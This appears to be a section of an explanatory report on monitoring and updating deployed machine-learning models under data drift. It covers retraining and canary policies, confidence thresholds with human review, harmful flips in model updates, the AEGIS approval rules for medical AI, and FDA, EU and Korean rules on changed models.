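In a clinic that sees 50 patients a day, a label delay of 800 cases lasts 16 days, and the whole cycle takes about 128 days. A hospital with ten times as many patients and the same 16-day wait would still need about 90 days, because its label delay would be 8,000 cases and RAR's rules would require a training window of at least 26,667.

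If the data change again before the cycle ends, the new model may be out of date when it enters service, or the canary may test it on cases unlike those it was trained on. Sadeghian and colleagues predicted that RAR would do badly on such streams. In one, the correct answers reversed every 2,253 cases, and RAR did worse than leaving the original model alone in 25 of 30 runs. In a stream of insect-sensor readings, changes were at least 25,497 cases apart, which was long enough for about four RAR cycles, and RAR did better than a policy of retraining at every signal.

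The prediction was fairly accurate across the seven streams that allowed a clear comparison. When retraining required few resources, RAR outperformed the policy of retraining at every signal on two of the three streams with enough time between changes. On the four streams without enough time, it did worse on three and about the same on the other. However, seven streams is a small sample, and one of RAR's two wins became a loss with a different type of model.

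### Thirteen streams and six alternatives

The main test used eight public data streams and five more made by adding drift or corruption to them. RAR competed with six other policies:

- never changing the model
- retraining every 2,700 cases
- retraining at every drift signal
- sending alerts without ever retraining
- retraining at every signal but with a canary
- retraining at a signal only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost

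Sadeghian and colleagues scored each policy by its net utility, which is the number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions. They measured the retraining penalty in prediction errors, so a penalty of 100 means that one retraining is as bad as 100 wrong predictions. The penalty for an alert was a twentieth of the retraining penalty, and the penalty for a rollback was a fifth of it.

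The main hypothesis, that RAR would beat the simpler policies on most streams and at most retraining costs, failed. With a retraining cost of one error, RAR did not come first on any stream. Either regular retraining or retraining at every signal did best on each one, although several policies effectively tied on a stream of poker hands with no drift.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because retraining carries almost no penalty when it counts as only one error. RAR did better when the penalty was higher. On four streams, there was a range of penalties in which it beat retraining at every signal, regular retraining and doing nothing.

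| Stream | Retraining cost at which RAR won, in errors |
|---|---|
| Electricity prices with a data fault, then drift | 41 to 1,013 |
| Forest cover | 146 to 1,706 |
| Forest cover with added gradual drift | 162 to 1,984 |
| Electricity prices with added abrupt drift | 237 to 961 |

Below each range, retraining takes so few resources that caution isn't worthwhile, and above it, retraining takes so many that leaving the model alone is better. Four of the other nine streams had no such range, and for the remaining five, whether one existed varied between runs.

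If retraining a model costs a lender $5,000 in computing and staff time, and an average error costs $20, the ratio is 250, which falls within all four ranges. If an average error costs $5,000, as it might in a hospital, the ratio is 1 and frequent retraining looks best. But a hospital may also have to get each new model approved, which could greatly raise the ratio.

The policy that weighed benefit against cost was the strongest rival. It retrained only if:

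accuracy lost × cases until the next drift ≥ cost of retraining

If a model has lost 5 percentage points of accuracy and the next drift is 10,000 cases away, retraining could prevent up to 500 errors, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than those errors would. This rule is optimistic because it assumes that the new model recovers all the lost accuracy. It still beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when each retraining cost the equivalent of 10 errors or fewer. When the cost was equivalent to 100 errors, the rule beat RAR on eight streams and lost on five. An organisation that knows its costs could sensibly begin with this rule.

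RAR's clearest advantage was that it did less unnecessary retraining. On electricity prices with one added drift, it retrained twice per run before that drift began, compared with 17 times when retraining at every signal. But some of those 17 may have been useful responses to real changes in prices. On the poker stream, regular retraining produced 379 new models with no gain in accuracy, while RAR produced no new models.

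### What a canary is for

Removing the canary and the rollbacks that depend on it raised RAR's score on 11 of the 13 streams when each retraining counted as one error. It lowered the score on one stream and made no difference on the poker hands. On forest cover, the version without a canary retrained 99 times per run instead of 61 and scored 14,242 points more, or about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. The 38 extra retrainings would cancel that gain only if each counted as about 370 errors, ignoring the penalties for alerts and rollbacks.

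A canary could be worth using even if it worsens the average score, because its purpose is to protect against the occasional very bad model. Insurance also loses money on average but protects against rare, large losses. A rough calculation shows when the canary's protection would justify the worse average.

Suppose a good new model would cut the error rate by 5 percentage points. The first canary stage lasts 2,300 cases, and the old model handles 1,840 of them, so the delay causes 92 extra errors. Suppose also that a bad new model would raise the error rate by 20 points, and that staff would take 5,000 cases to notice. Without a canary, the bad model would cause 1,000 extra errors. With one, it would handle 460 cases in the first stage and cause at most 92 extra errors before the rollback. The canary therefore prevents more errors than it causes if more than about 9% of new models are this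 bad. If a bad model's errors were ten times as serious, the canary would reduce overall harm if more than about 1% of new models were this bad.

The calculation leaves out the harm from good models being rejected by the canary, which was probably the larger harm in these streams. Small canaries can't reliably distinguish similar models. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of cases, 600 labelled cases are enough to reliably detect an accuracy gap of 2.4 percentage points, but detecting a 1-point gap requires nearly 3,400.

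Besides average scores, Sadeghian and colleagues recorded the largest fall in accuracy during each run, which is closer to what a canary should prevent. This measure also counts against the canary, because adding one to the policy of retraining at every signal reduced the fall on only 6 of 13 streams. They had planned a more direct test, comparing each new model with the old one on the next 5,000 cases, but cancelled it because some streams ended too soon.

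However, every error in these streams counts equally, and none of the streams includes an update that does serious harm without lowering accuracy. The GPT-4o update was such a case, and OpenAI's user trial, which relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, did not stop it. A canary protects people from a harm only if someone measures that harm. These results are a good reason to use a short canary or none for a model that prices electricity, but they are too narrow to justify dropping the canary for a model that affects medical treatment.

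A rollback carries a risk because it brings back the known faults that prompted the retraining, so staff need to know which version is in use and what is wrong with it.

### Moving only the threshold

Unlike RAR, which has to answer every case itself, many decision-support systems can pass doubtful cases to a person. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) tested responses to drift in one such system. A language model chose among five possible meanings of a user's request and gave a probability for its choice. If the probability was above a threshold, the software acted alone. Otherwise, a person decided. The system came with a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy on the cases it decided alone.

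A threshold that just reaches 95% accuracy in a sample is not good enough, because it may have done so by luck. Brom ran 190 tests without drift, each repeating the choice of threshold on thousands of samples and allowing accuracy to fall short of 95% in about 5% of them. Thresholds that just reached 95% in the sample exceeded this failure limit in 147 tests. Learn then Test, which starts with the highest threshold and lowers it for as long as a statistical test confirms at least 95% accuracy, stayed within the limit in all 190. The statistical test needs at least 59 labelled cases above the threshold, even if the model makes no mistakes.

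For the drift experiment, Brom created streams of 9,000 requests in which a change began between the 3,000th and 5,000th request. In one kind of drift, users began asking about topics missing from the model's training. In another, two pairs of answers swapped meanings. A wrong automatic action cost 10 units and each human review cost 1. The table gives the average cost per request and the share of 500-request blocks after the change in which accuracy fell below 95%.

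| Response | Cost, new topics | Blocks below 95% | Cost, swapped meanings | Blocks below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold for every block (Learn then Test) | 0.668 | 37% | 0.773 | 21% |
| Recalibration only | 0.742 | 57% | 0.781 | 38% |
| Retraining every 3,000 requests | 0.720 | 83% | 0.806 | 62% |
| Retraining when accuracy seems too low | 0.764 | 86% | 0.825 | 93% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.917 | 94% | 0.879 | 95% |
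| No response | 0.920 | 94% | 0.883 | 96% |

Brom's main hypothesis concerned the fourth policy, a Bayesian loop that retrained when the estimated probability that accuracy had fallen below 95% reached 99%. The hypothesis failed, largely because the loop reacted too late. The median delay before the first retraining was 1,924 requests after new topics appeared and 2,792 after meanings were swapped. The loop relied on random checks of 5% of the automatic decisions, or about 25 per block, to detect problems. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, the expected errors found per block would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5.

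Choosing a new threshold for every block worked best, but it relied on people to review many more requests. They reviewed 302 of every 1,000 requests in the streams with new topics and 572 in those with swapped meanings, compared with 110 and 133 for the loop. The result needs some caution because this method came last in an earlier round on shorter streams, and its comparison with the loop was exploratory.

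ACI also moves only a threshold, but it did hardly better than no response. It was designed to control how often a range misses the true value, rather than accuracy among automatic decisions. It may also have adjusted too slowly because its steps were small. If ACI had learned only from the 25 checks per block, with Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005, a rise in errors from 5% to 10% would have moved the working rate by about 0.006 per block.

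Discounting old results faster improved recalibration a good deal. The version in the table multiplies their weight by 0.9 after each block. Lowering this factor to 0.8 reduced the share of blocks below 95% from 57% to 26% for new topics and from 38% to 22% for swapped meanings, and slightly reduced the cost. On stable streams, the change raised the cost by only about 0.01 per request.

When Brom switched some streams from Portuguese to English, the model's accuracy hardly changed. In this case, the loop had the lowest average cost of all nine policies tested, while the scheduled policy retrained three times unnecessarily. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* and the RAR study therefore agree that a change in the data is not a sufficient reason to retrain.

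### Labels and people to take over

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on low-cost retraining. In the RAR study, frequent retraining did best when it cost almost nothing. In Brom's main analysis, changing the threshold did better than retraining, even though retraining was treated as free.

The difference probably comes from the labels and the people available. In the RAR study, every case got a label after 800 cases, so a policy that retrained frequently always had plenty of labels to learn from. The policy also had to answer every case, so it couldn't pass doubtful ones to someone else. Brom's system received labels only for cases that people reviewed, but those people could take over as soon as the threshold rose. A lender with spare loan officers is closer to Brom's system, while a website that ranks millions of products is closer to the RAR study.

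Speed matters most when the same change keeps returning. In another of Brom's streams, the rate of typing errors rose and fell every 2,000 requests. Accuracy fell below 95% in under 1% of blocks when each block had a new threshold, and in 44% when the model was retrained every 3,000 requests. A threshold can follow such a cycle, but a full RAR cycle takes more than three times as long.

When a harmful change lasts, a higher threshold mainly provides time to collect labels and train a better model. It works only if the people who receive the extra cases can handle them. A higher threshold for sepsis alerts would have spared Michigan's nurses some interruptions, but it would not have sent patients below the threshold to anyone for review. Even with reviewers, Brom's lowest-cost policy left more than a third of the blocks below 95% after new topics appeared. After a loss that large, someone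 has to decide whether to keep using the model while its replacement is prepared.

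## Testing and approving an updated model

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average than the old one and still give worse advice in some cases, including cases that users have stopped checking. The developer therefore needs to compare the two versions case by case before release. In medicine, a regulator may also have to approve the change.

### A more accurate update that does more harm

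Suppose a hospital's model gives the right advice in 900 of 1,000 cases. An update corrects 50 of the 100 errors but gets 30 cases wrong that the old version got right. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 harmful flips are only 3% of all cases, but they make up more than a third of the new version's errors. How much harm they do depends on whether doctors check those cases. Suppose the doctors have learned that the old version makes all its errors among 400 of the patients and none among the 600 routine ones. They accept the routine advice unchecked and examine the rest, where they catch 90% of the errors. With the old version, 10 errors reach patients. If all 30 harmful flips are in routine cases, the doctors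 miss all of them and 5 of the remaining 50 errors, so 35 reach patients. Even if only three of the harmful flips were in routine cases, more errors would reach patients than with the old version.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They called an update compatible to the extent that it keeps the answers the old version got right, which here is 870 of 900, or 96.7%. They also proposed a way to train for compatibility:

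training loss = ordinary error + λ × error on cases the old version got right

A larger λ means fewer harmful flips but usually a smaller gain in accuracy.

This update would probably pass the canary test described earlier. On 600 labelled cases, the new version would do better than the old one on about 30 and worse on about 18, which gives a z of 1.7 when the test requires only 1. A developer therefore has to count harmful flips separately. It also helps if specialists read them, because the flips may have something in common, such as occurring in patients on dialysis, and the developer can then fix the problem or warn users about it.

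### Four ways to update a diabetes model

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) measured how updates affect individual predictions. They used four public datasets from US studies of type 1 diabetes, with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20. The model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

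They split each dataset into six batches by date and compared four policies: never retraining, retraining on the latest batch, retraining on all past data, and retraining on a random sample of past data about as large as one batch. Besides AUROC, they measured:

- **Stability:** the flip rate, which is the share of predictions that change from one version to the next. It would be 8% in the hospital example.
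- **Arbitrariness:** how often models trained on different random resamples of the same data disagree about the same patient.
- **Fairness:** the gaps between groups in AUROC, in the share of high-risk weeks the model catches, and in the share of all weeks it flags.

The table gives the range of average results when they grouped patients by sex, age, caregivers' education and household income.

| Policy | AUROC | Gap in high-risk weeks caught | Arbitrariness |
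|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.59–0.62 | 16–25 points | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch only | 0.60–0.61 | 13–20 points | 0.11 |
| Random sample of past data | 0.64–0.65 | 13–17 points | 0.09–0.10 |
| All past data | 0.64–0.65 | 12–17 points | 0.07–0.08 |

The random sample was no larger than the latest batch but gave better predictions, so including a mix of periods seems to have mattered more than the amount of data. Training on all the data mainly made the predictions less arbitrary. Bilionis and colleagues write that using only the latest batch consistently widened the gaps between groups, but the results in their table are more mixed. Using only the latest batch gave the smallest gap between boys and girls in catching high-risk weeks, while never retraining gave the largest.

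Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Unstable predictions were more common for older children (4.2%, against 1.3% for younger children), girls, and children from households with less income or education. Each dataset had only 99 to 181 people, so most of these differences amount to one or two people per dataset. The flip rate counts both corrections and new errors, so the study doesn't show how many flips were harmful.

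Bilionis and colleagues compared models that were about equally accurate and found that any two typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions. The models were weak, with an AUROC of 0.65 at best, and stronger ones would probably disagree less. Still, a developer with several similarly accurate candidates can choose the one with the fewest harmful flips and lose almost no accuracy.

They also tried withholding predictions for patients who were unlike anyone in the training data. This usually improved the remaining predictions, and in several datasets many of the excluded patients had unstable predictions. But the model withheld advice more often from children in lower-income households. Frequent gaps in advice affected 8.4% of them, compared with 5.3% of children in higher-income households.

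### How AEGIS judges a new version

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, published a set of rules for approving updates in *npj Digital Medicine* in October. The team, based mainly at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, designed AEGIS to answer two questions in each round: whether the new version is fit for release, and whether the version in use is still safe. A round has five steps:

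1. Staff label a batch of new cases. Experts review some of the labels, and staff set uncertain cases aside.
2. Software compares the batch with earlier data and tests the version in use on it.
3. The batch joins the training data, and the software trains a new version.
4. The software tests the new version on the "golden" dataset, a fixed set of cases that no version ever trains on.
5. The new version receives one of four verdicts, and the version in use may receive an alarm.

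The software checks the verdicts from strictest to most lenient and gives the first that applies. These thresholds come from a preprint by Afdideh and colleagues on a sepsis model. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags. The drift score is the share of 34 inputs that differ significantly from earlier data on a KS test.

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity is below 0.65, or another safety measure misses its minimum |
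| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 0.66, specificity is below 0.60, or sensitivity is over 0.015 lower than the first approved version's |
| Conditional approval | The drift score is between 0.30 and 0.70, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Alarm for the version in use | On the new batch, its sensitivity is below 0.65 or clearly lower than on the golden dataset, or the drift score is above 0.90 |

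### The sepsis test

The sepsis test used public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, with 4,067 of them in the golden dataset.

| Round | New batch | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from the same hospital | 0.72–0.75 | 0 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.81 | 0.41 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0 | Clinical review |
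| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.00 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.82 | 0.03 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted values and labels | 0.43 | 1.00 | Reject, with alarm |

Afdideh and colleagues built rounds 6 to 10 to produce particular results, so the test shows that the software follows its rules but not that the rules are good. Some of the results suggest the rules need improvement.

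AEGIS approved the version in round 8 even though it was slightly less sensitive than the one just sent to clinical review. It did so because an alarm suspends the comparison with the first approved version. A hospital might accept a weaker replacement if the version in use was failing, but here the failure came from 100 artificial records. On the golden dataset, the last fully approved version had a sensitivity of 0.753, well above the replacement's 0.697.

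The drift rules also have a gap. A drift score of 0.41 leads to conditional approval, but a score of 0.80 falls between the range for conditional approval and the threshold for an alarm. If every other check passed, the ordered rules would approve the new version without conditions.

In round 10, the corrupted records made up just over half of the training data. The design calls for quality control before new cases join the training data, but in this test the software added every batch whatever the verdict, so the next version would have learned from the same corrupted records. The rejected version had an AUROC of 0.912, close to the first version's 0.922. Because it still ranked patients almost as well, a lower alert threshold might have restored much of its sensitivity.

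A separate test used real differences between the two hospitals instead of artificial changes. At the 0.30 threshold, the drift score flagged none of the batches of 100 patients from the second hospital, 11% of the batches of 200, and all of the batches of 500. It gave no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from the first hospital. The same difference between hospitals can therefore lead to approval or conditional approval, depending on batch size. A small hospital would need to combine several batches or use a lower threshold.

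AEGIS has the same weakness as the canary test. Its verdicts depend on totals, so an update with 30 harmful flips and 50 corrections would look like an improvement. Afdideh and colleagues suggest detecting deliberately poisoned data by running older versions of the model in the background and watching for sudden disagreement. The same comparison would also reveal harmful flips.

### The brain-tumour test

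The second test used a model that outlines brain tumours on MRI scans. It measured accuracy by the Dice score, which is 1 if the model's outline matches the experts' exactly and 0 if they don't overlap. In this test, AEGIS could only approve or reject new versions, with or without an alarm. It rejected any version that scored below 0.676 or below the last approved version.

The golden dataset contained scans from 200 patients who had already had treatment. As the training data grew from 200 to 1,350 scans, the score rose from 0.646 to 0.742, and AEGIS approved versions 3 to 7. The later training batches contained scans from before surgery. The score on the golden dataset then fell, and AEGIS rejected the last five versions:

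| Version | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.742 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.707 | 0.698 |

Versions 8 to 11 scored at least 0.90 on the incoming scans, compared with 0.84 for version 6. Rejecting updates protected patients like those in the golden dataset but might have withheld a better model from patients awaiting surgery. A hospital that treats both groups would need a golden dataset for each, or two models.

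Small changes in the rules could also change the verdicts. Afdideh and colleagues found that if AEGIS allowed a drop of slightly more than 0.019, it would approve all five rejected versions. Each approval would lower the standard for the next version, so the score could fall by 0.044 in total without any single drop exceeding the limit. Comparing every version with a fixed reference as well as with the last release would prevent this if the limit on the total fall was tight enough. The minimum of 0.676 was too low to prevent it here.

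### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan allows the maker to get permission for specific changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the plan should contain, and FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts:

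- **Description of modifications:** each planned change, how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals.
- **Modification protocol:** how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed in advance.
- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

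FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one, which would help catch the gradual decline in the brain-tumour example. If a version fails for a reason connected with the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release that version. The guidance isn't binding, but the plan has a basis in federal law, and a maker that departs from an authorised plan risks having its product seized.

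Suppose FDA has authorised a sepsis model for adults, with a plan that allows yearly retraining and two new brands of blood analyser.

| Change | What the maker can do |
|---|---|
| Retrain on new adult patients and pass every agreed test | Release the update under the plan |
| Accept results from one of the two listed analysers, after the agreed tests | Release the update under the plan |
| Lower a pass mark after a version fails | Probably make a new submission |
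| Add a significant input that the plan does not mention | Probably make a new submission |
| Offer the model for children | Almost certainly make a new submission |
| Change the plan itself | In general, make a new submission |

A plan can cover use in a particular group of patients within the approved population, but changes must keep the device within its intended use. FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and continuous learning, and suggests that makers limit the extent of these updates.

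The labelling should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. Doctors who have learned when to trust a model would find it more useful to know which kinds of patients now get different advice. A maker could also add a limit on harmful flips to its pass marks, for example no more than 1% of cases overall and none among patients who need emergency treatment.

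### EU and Korean rules on changed models

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, even if the provider never changes the model.

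Makers of medical AI must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation. Afdideh and colleagues point out that EU law currently has no equivalent to the FDA's plan for medical devices, and that the meaning of "substantial modification" is still unclear. A change that the AI Act exempts could therefore still require review under the device rules.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

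South Korea has a separate law for digital medicine, the Digital Medical Products Act. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026), a viewpoint by researchers in South Korea, describes the act as one of the first comprehensive laws for medical AI that learns. The viewpoint argues that the American, European and Korean approaches all recognise that a single assessment before launch is not enough for such systems.

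### Locked models or continuous learning

A locked model stays the same until its maker releases a new version, while a continuously learning model adjusts itself as data arrive. Lee et al. (2026) note that the frequency and scope of changes affect both the risk and the feasibility of oversight.

The best argument for locking a model is that people can test it before it affects anyone. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, recommend a locked version for each clinical release, with a record of the data and software behind it. They also recommend that the laboratory reassess performance whenever someone retrains the model, changes a threshold or alters how it reads its inputs. With such a record, an investigator can reproduce the advice a patient received. Locking also gives users time to learn a version's weaknesses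 and staff a chance to find corrupted data before the model learns from it.

The best argument for continuous learning is that a locked model gets worse between releases. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, add that a model that evolves with clinical practice may need less maintenance. They also warn that not every kind of model can learn this way, and that regulators and users may not accept it.

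The benefit depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a month and loses half a percentage point of accuracy each month, and each new version fully restores the lost accuracy. The table shows how many errors this decline causes.

| Release schedule | Average loss of accuracy | Extra errors per year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 points | 360 |
| Quarterly | 0.75 points | 90 |
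| Monthly | 0.25 points | 30 |

Quarterly releases would prevent three-quarters of the errors that yearly releases allow. Even an ideal continuous learner could prevent only 90 more errors, or fewer if labels arrived late. Under these assumptions, releasing locked versions more often would be better for a hospital than giving up testing them. If the model lost half a point every day, quarterly releases would be far too slow.

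Locked versions with planned releases therefore seem the better default for models that guide treatment. Continuous learning suits tasks where conditions change quickly, labels arrive soon and mistakes do little harm, such as ranking products on a website. Feedback loops, which Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses, are another reason for caution about continuous learning. A sensible compromise is to lock the model but let software adjust its alert threshold within limits that people have tested.

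### Who monitors a model and who can switch it off

Hospitals have long relied on users' complaints to find failing models. Davis and colleagues regard complaints as a last resort and propose dividing the work of maintaining models between two groups. Data scientists, working with clinicians, would design models to resist drift, then monitor their accuracy and update them. Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff would watch for planned changes, such as a new laboratory code or guideline, and investigate complaints. The staff who manage a model could update or disable it.

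The maker can compare results across many hospitals, and FDA expects it to keep monitoring safety and performance after an update. But it may not know that one hospital has changed its laboratory codes. The maker's contract with a hospital should therefore state who monitors what, how quickly each side must report a problem, and whether the hospital can return to an earlier version on its own.

Someone the staff can reach at any hour, such as a senior clinician on duty, should have the authority to switch a model off. Waiting for a committee could take days, during which a faulty model might affect hundreds of patients. Switching it back on is less urgent, so it makes sense to require the model's owner and a clinical lead to review the evidence first. A lender could divide the authority the same way between its operations manager and its head of credit risk.

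Switching off a model can also harm patients if staff depend on it. In round 10 of the AEGIS sepsis test, the new version was unfit for release and the version in use had triggered an alarm, so neither was a safe choice. A hospital in that position needs a procedure that works without the model, such as regular checks by nurses using a paper score, and its staff need to have practised it recently.
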